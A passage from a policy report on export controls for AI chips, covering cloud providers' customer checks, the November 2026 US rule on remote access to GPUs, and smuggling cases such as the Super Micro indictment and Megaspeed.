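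For customers whose use grows over time, Egan and Heim suggest sending warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cutting off anyone who reaches it without having passed the checks. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more.

A customer can also split an order to stay below the threshold. Bank customers did this when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, and the practice became known as structuring. Heim and colleagues think structuring would be difficult in AI. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer would have to spread its training across more than ten providers.

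That argument doesn't work for the export rule's much lower threshold. A tenant could rent 757 H200s in each of six unconnected data centers and have more than 4,500 chips without crossing the threshold at any of them. The scattered chips would be much worse than one large cluster for training models, but they could run finished models well enough.

To catch a customer who splits an order among several providers, the providers would have to compare customer lists. Egan and Heim mention a cryptographic technique, private set intersection, that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. They also want the US government to explain what antitrust law allows, since the law may restrict competitors from sharing information.

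### What the provider can see

Once the tenant starts work, the provider can compare its account of itself with how it uses the chips. Heim and colleagues examined what providers can observe without reading customers' code or data, and how easily a customer could disguise it:

| What the provider can observe | What it may reveal | How easily a customer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, internet address, device language | Who the customer claims to be | Customers can fake much of it |
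| Chips reserved and how the network connects them | Whether large-scale training is possible | Very difficult or impossible |
| Hours in use | The most computing the customer can have done | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use | How hard the chips are working | Possible, but at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between servers | Whether they are working on the same job | Possible, but probably at a cost in efficiency |

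Only the top row contains information about the customer's identity, and that information is the easiest to fake. The operator can still use the technical data to detect a false story. If the Singapore firm said it was running a shopping chatbot, the operator would expect a steady flow of messages to and from the internet. If it instead saw thousands of chips working at a constant rate and exchanging data with one another, with little internet traffic, the work would look much more like a large training run.

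Software can help recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. But in most such research, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and real customers' use is more varied. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm leads to a government report. They propose that providers investigate uncertain cases further.

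How much a provider can see depends on the contract. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the server, but the provider still controls the network and can measure power use. Confidential computing hides the customer's code and data even from the provider. It might also let a customer prove a specific claim, for example that it did not train on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Developers have yet to show that these techniques work in everyday use.

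### Genuine papers, hidden owners

The simplest way to deceive a provider is to forge documents. Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to use neural networks to generate convincing photos of fake identity cards, and warn that the same technology could produce false business documents. Checking with the issuing registry should expose an invented company, but it won't reveal a real company's hidden owner.

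A shell company has no substantial business of its own, and anyone can buy one online within hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The buyer can add a nominee, someone who lends their name as the legal owner. The certificate of incorporation and the nominee's passport are then both genuine, but neither identifies the person who controls the company.

Some governments have set up registries of beneficial owners to solve this problem. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) notes that the registries promoted by Britain and the European Union relied on companies to tell the truth without requiring proof. For example, the British registry listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven".

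Egan and Heim had hoped that a U.S. requirement for companies to report their owners, due to start in 2024, would make shell companies less useful for evasion. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that FinCEN was ending the requirement for American companies and deleting the data Americans had already submitted. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). A cloud provider will therefore have to identify the owner of a Delaware shell company without these reports.

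### Tests on company sellers and banks

Findley and his co-authors measured how easy it is to buy an untraceable company by emailing firms that set up companies. They posed as consultants from various countries and asked which identity documents they would have to provide. International rules require these firms to establish who really owns each company.

In 2010–11, researchers contacted almost 3,800 firms a total of 7,146 times. Of the replies, 22% offered a company without asking for any identification. The share rises to 48% if it includes those that would accept an uncertified copy of an identity document, which is probably what BYU News' *Money laundering made easy* means by "nearly half".

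Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 approaches. Of all approaches, including those that got no reply, 10% produced an offer that required no identification, compared with 8.7% in the first experiment. They are cautious about interpreting the change because the two lists of firms differed, but they found no sign of improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

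Registration in a rich country did not guarantee that a company's owner could be traced. In the first round, a buyer needed about ten approaches to be offered an untraceable company in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and more than 25 in offshore financial centers. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also found lower compliance in OECD countries than in tax havens. American firms seldom replied, but over 40% of those that did offered an untraceable company. It would be a mistake for a cloud provider to relax its checks for companies registered in the United States.

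Banks are a closer comparison for cloud providers, because they deal with customers over a long period and are supposed to look harder at risky ones. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up shell companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. The banks treated companies that suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion almost the same as those that looked harmless.

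Researchers used 12 companies to approach 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and unanswered emails. But in about a third of the replies requesting more documents, the sender did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. It also made little difference whether the company claimed annual revenue of $500,000 or $30 million. Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest that banks may be following routines regardless of risk or reward.

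These results may understate how well cloud providers would check their customers. The researchers measured replies to emails, and a bank that answered carelessly might still have checked properly before opening an account. A provider negotiating a contract for 4,000 chips has more contact with its customer than these emails involved. Egan and Heim also expect so few customers of this size that government investigators could check some of them independently.

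The results for company-formation firms apply more directly, because a cloud provider's checks start with documents that those firms supply. A dishonest customer can also try many providers. If each had a one-in-ten chance of accepting a false identity, a customer who approached 20 would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. The one-in-ten figure comes from company formation, and the rate for cloud providers could be very different. But even quite a low rate would give a determined customer a good chance of success if the providers did not share information about refusals.

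### Providers that look away

A provider may also prefer not to know who its customer is. A customer renting 4,000 chips brings in a lot of money, and the staff who sign the contract may earn a commission. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied the suspicious-activity reports that US banks file and concluded that lax banks and criminal customers tend to do business with each other. If the same happens in cloud computing, the least careful providers will attract the customers who most need checking.

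Cloud companies could encourage staff to follow the rules for checking customers by not paying commission to those who approve them. *Incentives and culture in risk compliance* (Sheedy, Zhang and Tam, 2019) reports an experiment with 269 finance professionals. A fixed salary raised the share who followed the rules by up to 25.1 percentage points compared with pay linked to profits, and productivity did not fall.

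Penalties also affect whether companies follow reporting rules. Egan and Heim describe how US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and many banks ignored them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports. For cloud providers, Egan and Heim recommend substantial fines for deliberate violations and suggest rewards for whistleblowers. Heim and colleagues add that governments might license providers. Heim and colleagues are especially concerned about AI developers that own their data centers or have close financial ties to their provider, because both sides may benefit from a false report.

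Avellar and Grunewald propose two kinds of audit and rate both as moderately effective. In a KYC compliance audit, an accredited auditor or screening platform would report on each of a chip exporter's large customers in a standard format. BIS software would then compare the reports with export licences and shipping records, so an exporter couldn't avoid scrutiny by leaving a customer out. Renting out a chip creates no shipping record, so a similar audit of cloud providers would need another record to check the reports against, such as a chip registry.

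In a compute provisioning audit, a cloud provider would use its allocation logs and bills twice a year to calculate how much computing each customer had received, then check the total against the hours it had billed. The Singapore firm's order comes to 8.64 million chip-hours. If the operator had billed only 6 million but power records showed all 4,000 chips at full load throughout, the auditor would want to know who had used the other 2.64 million.

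Such an audit would reveal unrecorded use but not a front company or a sublease, because it relies on the customer names in the provider's files. The auditors would need supervision. BIS has no accreditation system for them yet, and an auditor paid by the provider might also be tempted to ignore violations.

### Privacy and small providers

Customers may not want their cloud provider to report on them, especially if they keep valuable trade secrets on its servers. Heim and colleagues reply that their design does not examine code or data and applies only to a small number of large companies. They add that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects individuals much more strictly than companies. This is only partly reassuring, because customer checks also collect the home addresses and passport details of directors and owners.

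Foreign customers also worry about what governments might do with the information. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. Europe's highest court has also struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. To ease these concerns, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report customers from US-allied countries to those customers' own governments, which could share some information with Washington.

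Customers who still object could move to providers in countries with weaker rules. Egan and Heim warn that the United States could then lose both business and oversight, so they want other countries to adopt similar checks. Heim and colleagues consider making access to advanced chips conditional on such checks, but this would work only while the United States and its partners led in chipmaking.

The checks could also burden small providers more than Microsoft or Google, because small providers have fewer compliance staff and fewer customers to spread the cost across. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this could concentrate the market further, and propose common standards and open-source tools to help. Egan and Heim expected the problem to be limited, because only a few well-resourced providers had enough chips to train a frontier model. But at the export rule's threshold of 758 H200s,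 a provider with a single modest data center would also have to run the checks.

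## What does US law require of those who rent out chips?

Until November 2026, US export controls gave cloud providers little reason to check who was behind a customer. The controls applied when a chip changed country or owner, and renting one out changes neither. BIS has now extended them to data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, so operators must find out who their customers are.

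### Why renting needed no licence

Export controls cover goods, software and technical information, and a customer renting computing power from a data center receives none of these. The customer sends in a program and data and gets back the results. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise concluded that a company that let foreigners use a program on its US server was not exporting the program, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

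The law therefore treated buying chips very differently from renting them. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a licence to receive even one H200, but it could rent 4,000 of them without one. The withdrawal of another export rule had cast doubt on whether the licence requirement applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, until BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

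Chinese companies used this option on a large scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government had mostly chosen this system, and for good reasons. One reason is that a provider can cut off a tenant, as Egan and Heim noted. But someone must first notice that the tenant is a problem, and export law placed no general duty on providers to look for such tenants.

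### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and IP addresses, and to verify the customer's identity. Their foreign resellers would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

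Commerce appears never to have issued a final version of its proposed rule. The identity checks were based on a January 2021 executive order about cyberattacks, and the reports on AI training were based on the 2023 order that President Trump later revoked.

Even if the proposal had taken effect, it would not have covered the sublease in the Malaysian example. It applied to US cloud companies and their resellers, and the Malaysian operator is neither. The November rule can cover that operator because it applies to the chips.

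### What the November rule requires

BIS still regulates the chip, but its new rule also restricts which customers a data center may serve with it. This is narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule. Wiley notes that BIS has not entirely overturned its old position on cloud computing.

The basic test is whether an exporter has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data center supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China or the other embargoed places. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable.

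A licence can also become necessary after the sale, as in the Malaysian sublease. US export regulations already treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item, and the new rule extends this to renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule applies even if the party holding the chips was not involved in the original sale. For example, an operator that bought used chips from a bankrupt competitor would have the same duty as the first buyer.

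The rule also applies to chips in foreign-made servers. US export rules often exempt a foreign product that contains only a small share of controlled US parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on this exemption here.

Under the rule, BIS will review applications to rent chips to Chinese companies case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to H200 sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Kuala Lumpur subsidiary might therefore still find it easier to rent H200s than to buy them.

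Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS warns that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to an operator that needs to buy each new generation of chips.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. A temporary, conditional exemption also covers shipments already on their way, which AIAIAI.FYI says must finish by December 21, 2026.

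The separate licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other high-risk countries applies regardless of who the tenants will be. The exemption for companies with a US headquarters depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). As BIS describes it, this exemption covers only the licence for those five countries, so a US cloud company with a data center in Malaysia would still need a licence to supply a Chinese company above the threshold.

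BIS also wants foreign governments to help. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

### The threshold in chips

To find how many chips reach the threshold, divide it by the TPP of one chip. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200:

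12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So 757 H100s are just below the threshold, and the 758th crosses it. Newer chips reach it sooner:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to cross the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

In its January 2026 notice, BIS listed the H200 and AMD's MI325X among chips with a TPP below 21,000, which is consistent with the H200's figure. At a TPP of 21,000 per chip, it would take 572 chips to cross the threshold.

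By the standards of frontier AI, this is a small cluster. It is about half a percent of the H100s that xAI had at Colossus in June 2025. The threshold is equivalent to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second. At the 34% utilisation assumed earlier for the Singapore firm's order, a tenant just below the threshold could perform the following number of operations in a year:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.34 × 31,536,000 ≈ 8 × 10²⁴

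At that rate, it would need more than 12 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the revoked 2023 order required a report. BIS has therefore set the threshold far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The low threshold better fits BIS's other stated aim of controlling where Chinese companies run advanced models. It also makes it harder for a tenant to combine several smaller rentals into a large total.

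BIS tries to limit such splitting by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H200s in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence.

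The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. BIS's introduction to it refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Five unrelated Chinese tenants with 152 H200s each would cross the threshold if operators must add their customers together, but none would come close if each tenant counts separately. A cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power they provide to customers from embargoed countries separate from the rest, which would make the total easier to calculate.

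### The Malaysian example under the rule

The US server maker, the Malaysian operator and the Singapore firm may each have different duties, depending on when the sublease begins and what they know. Assume that all 4,000 chips are H200s:

| Situation | Licence needed | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The server maker ships the chips in 2027 and knows of no Chinese tenant | For Malaysia | The server maker |
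| The server maker knows a Chinese-owned company will use at least 758 | For Malaysia and for remote access | The server maker |
| The sublease begins after an honest sale | For remote access | The owner, operator or other party making the transfer |
| The sublease was already running above the threshold on November 19, 2026 | For remote access, by February 17, 2027 | The data center, if it wants to continue the service |
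| The Chinese-owned company uses only 700, with no linked sites or other Chinese tenants | None for remote access | Nobody, unless its use grows |

The application for the Malaysian licence lets BIS ask the server maker about the operator and its customers before the chips leave. But BIS cannot learn at that stage about a sublease arranged later. Once the chips are running, BIS depends on the companies in Malaysia and Singapore to recognise that a licence has become necessary.

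Adding a few chips can change whether an operator should stop an order. If the Chinese-owned company increased its order from 700 H200s to 760, the operator might see a routine request from the Singapore firm for 60 more chips. An operator that did not know who was using the first 700 would have no reason to stop the order.

### A duty on the chip, a fact about the tenant

The legal duty applies however many times the chip is resold, and in almost any country. But whether the owner needs a licence depends on where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The operator has to find this out by verifying the customer, because no signature or location check can establish it. The November rule therefore combines the two approaches by using the government's power over hardware to make companies investigate the people who use it.

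BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed places. This due diligence is broader than the test for a licence. Suppose Chinese investors own 40% of a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore. The data center operator would have to look into the investors, but their stake alone would not bring the company under the licence requirement. The stake might still be a warning sign that somebody had arranged the ownership to avoid the rule.

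The exemption for recommender systems depends on purpose, which is even harder to check. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H200s and says it uses 300 of them for shopping recommendations. If BIS does not count those 300, the remaining 700 are below the threshold. The retailer could switch the 300 overnight to training a language model, and the operator might notice only if it compared the chips' activity with the retailer's description.

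Hardware checks could make this work easier. If BIS had a chip registry and reliable location data, it could calculate the total TPP at every site. A data center with 500 H200s and no links to others could not cross the threshold even if all its customers were Chinese, so BIS could concentrate on tenants at larger or linked sites. The Chip Security Act might help create these records, but until then BIS has to rely heavily on what exporters and operators report.

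### What lawyers and analysts dispute

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule an important step against loopholes that China had exploited for years (the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS calls the new control a logical extension of its existing controls.

The government made the rule in an unusual way. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. The rule was also "interim final", so it took effect before the public could comment. Commerce cited its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips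 abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites could still change. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address both in their comments. The firm also calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese remote users "significant but contestable". That dispute could affect whether operators who relied on the 2009 opinion face penalties for what they did before November.

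Data centers in the United States are another weak point. BIS describes the control as applying to data centers "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies only when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip that stays in Texas. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A tenant that can no longer rent 4,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence could try to rent them in Texas instead.

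Some sellers seem to be avoiding the whole region. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. These reports do not show how much of the disruption comes from the restriction on renting, because sellers also need time to get the new licences for those countries. Sales of used chips could create another problem, since each one gives BIS a new owner to track.

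SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would fit the threshold, because scattered clusters below it are better suited to running models than to training them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House has passed it. On November 12, Patel and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that it or something similar would advance. They support some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones would harm US interests. On December 3, Senator Scott agreed to add three export-control bills to the defense bill, but the Remote Access Security Act was not among them. Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming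 legislation the next day.

The Act could strengthen BIS's position if an operator challenged the November rule in court. BIS held for years that cloud computing was outside its regulations, and a challenger could quote that opinion. With explicit authority from Congress, BIS could regulate access to a chip without having to treat a new tenant as a transfer of it. It might then be able to cover Chinese companies that rent chips in Texas. But the Act would mainly grant authority, so BIS would still have to decide which tenants need a licence and what a provider must do to identify them.

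## Which known cases would each method have caught?

By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). These cases, and others that reporters uncovered, show how Chinese companies have got around the controls. They account for only part of the problem, since smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies have rented an unknown amount of computing power in other countries.

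### How much smuggling, and how much renting?

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on their speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100, so a B200 counts as more than two. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

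Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates by simulation. For the first, it listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gave 700,000.

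The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median assumption is that reporters and investigators detect a quarter of it, but Epoch considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS (2025) covered only 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended its figure to 2025. Epoch AI converted all three to H100-equivalents (90% ranges in brackets):

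| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Same as CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are less independent than they look, because Epoch AI also borrowed much of its grey-market method from CNAS. Customs data provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, although two countries' trade figures seldom match exactly.

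Two cases make up almost 90% of the documented part of Epoch AI's estimate. The Super Micro indictment accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. If Megaspeed turned out to have diverted nothing, the documented total would fall by nearly 40%.

Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates of renting are much rougher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025 are available for rent. That is an upper limit for customers of every nationality, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese companies use. But renting only about 7% of that capacity would match Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power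 without customer checks or something similar.

Known cases are also a biased test of any new method, because they include only what investigators have already found. More careful smugglers may have escaped notice, and they might escape a location check too.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, as the Justice Department announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, and Sun was a contractor. Prosecutors valued the servers at about $2.5 billion.

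The alleged scheme relied on a front company in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment. Liaw and Chang told its executives to order servers from Super Micro, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, alleges that Company-1 had no room to store or use so many servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly trace $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025.

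Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The allegations against both remain unproved. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters.

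The dummy servers that prosecutors describe were meant to deceive inspectors who counted labels. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Smugglers had used similar tricks earlier. Gregory Allen's testimony to a House committee quoted a December 2024 press investigation, which found that they were copying serial numbers from servers they had already sent to China and attaching them to other servers.

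The dummies would not have passed a location check, because a non-working replica cannot sign a challenge. If the rules had required every chip to send its first reply within 30 days of delivery, chips that went to China in April and May 2025 would have been overdue by the end of June, almost nine months before the indictment. The check would not have shown where they were, and Company-1 could have said they were still in storage. But an inspector could then have asked to see the warehouse and switch on a few of the servers.

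On-chip licensing might have helped less at first. A licence identifies a chip but not its location, so Company-1 could have applied for renewals and emailed the files to its customers in China. Licensing would have helped once officials grew suspicious. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors made the case public. A hold affects only future deliveries, but if BIS had also controlled licences, it could have refused to renew them for servers already shipped.

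A customer check could have caught this case earliest, before the first server left. Anyone who compared Company-1's orders with its data centers should have seen that it lacked the space. The seller would normally make that comparison, but prosecutors allege that people inside the seller were directing the orders, so an independent auditor would have had a better chance. Checks on cloud tenants would not have helped, because smugglers allegedly moved the chips instead of renting them out.

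### The Singapore fraud case

According to Transformer, Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, reportedly because of evidence that smugglers were sending chips from the country to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. A fraud conviction would not by itself prove that DeepSeek received the chips.

Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000.

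If the Singapore chips followed this route, a location check would have shown within weeks of delivery that their replies were overdue. But the company listed in the registry might no longer have existed when investigators looked for it. The check would have been more useful for stopping the next order, if the supplier recognised the same people behind a new company name.

Licensing would create a problem for smugglers who rely on disposable shell companies, because someone would have to keep applying for renewals for as long as the chips run. The shell company's operators would have to keep answering the authority's questions for years, or the Chinese buyer's chips would stop working.

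A supplier's customer check might have prevented the sale, but a fraud charge suggests that somebody gave false answers, presumably to the companies that supplied the servers. Asking who will use the chips is not enough if nobody verifies the answer.

The route still seems to be in use. In November 2026, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers while Malaysia and Singapore stepped up their investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight GPUs, the total would be 7,336 GPUs.

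### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a harder case because no one has established whether it diverted any chips. It began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reports cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). From 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

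Those imports contained at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The difference is about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the total. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at places that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows that none of them were diverted.

The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but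 did not say that any had occurred.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

With a complete registry, a location check would have identified the particular chips that were not replying. Even a small physical inspection could have revealed a gap this large. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, a random sample of ten serial numbers would have had a 99% chance of including at least one:

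1 − (86 ÷ 136)¹⁰ ≈ 99%

The inspector would need a list of the serial numbers of all the chips Megaspeed had imported, not just those it chose to show. Either check would have shown that chips were unaccounted for, but Megaspeed would still have had to explain why.

Expiring licences would have helped even if nobody had explained where the missing GPUs were. In June 2025, the authority could have renewed the licences of the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia had found and refused to renew the rest until somebody accounted for them. This would not have affected unused chips in a warehouse, but any running in China would have stopped or slowed down within days or weeks, depending on how long their licences lasted. Without that power, Nvidia could refuse new sales but could not affect the chips it had already delivered.

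By checking company records, Nvidia could have learned that its customer Megaspeed had changed its name and owner in 2023. But a search for current directors in 2025 would probably have missed Alice Huang. Liang reports that she was a director only from March to November 2023, although BIS interviewed her as chief executive in 2025. Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata, moved its registered address in April 2026, and reporters who visited that November found an interior design firm there.

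Another warning sign was a financial arrangement between Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. BIS put both companies on the Entity List. A check that covers only tenants and the chips' legal owners could miss a company that provides finance, because it may be neither.

Megaspeed was a cloud provider, so a rule requiring providers to verify their customers would have relied on the company under investigation. An outside auditor would have had to compare the company's customer list with its bills, power use and chip inventory.

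Better evidence might not have led to faster action. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List about 17 months after agents visited the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted the listing for months (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). In 2025, a location check could have given officials a list of chips that did not respond, but they would still have had to agree on what to do about it.

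### Renting without hiding

When renting is lawful, there is no indictment to examine. In the best-known example, China's leading AI companies reportedly used Malaysian data centers before the November rule.

Chip tracking would not have caught a Chinese developer that rented 4,000 H200s from a Malaysian operator in 2025 under its own name, because the chips would have passed every location check and kept working under the operator's on-chip licences.

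The operator would have known who the customer was on the day it signed the contract, but it had no general duty to tell BIS. A reporting requirement like the one Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 could have given the US government a figure for Chinese renting instead of a ceiling of 9 million H100-equivalents.

But such checks would probably work less well now. In 2025, a Chinese tenant had little reason to hide behind another company. The November rule gives tenants a reason to conceal their identity and providers a reason not to check carefully.

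### Smuggling that starts in the United States

Some smugglers buy chips in the United States instead of ordering them through a foreign front company. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four US residents for conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs to China. In another case, the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand.

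The Chip Security Act would do little to catch these buyers directly. It requires exported chips to have a security mechanism, but a smuggler does not intend to comply. A location check could catch a smuggled chip only if the chipmaker had also enabled the feature on chips sold domestically and somebody expected the chip to reply from an American address.

A seller's customer check would come sooner. Findley and colleagues' results give sellers no reason to assume that an American buyer is safer than a foreign one.

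### What each method covers

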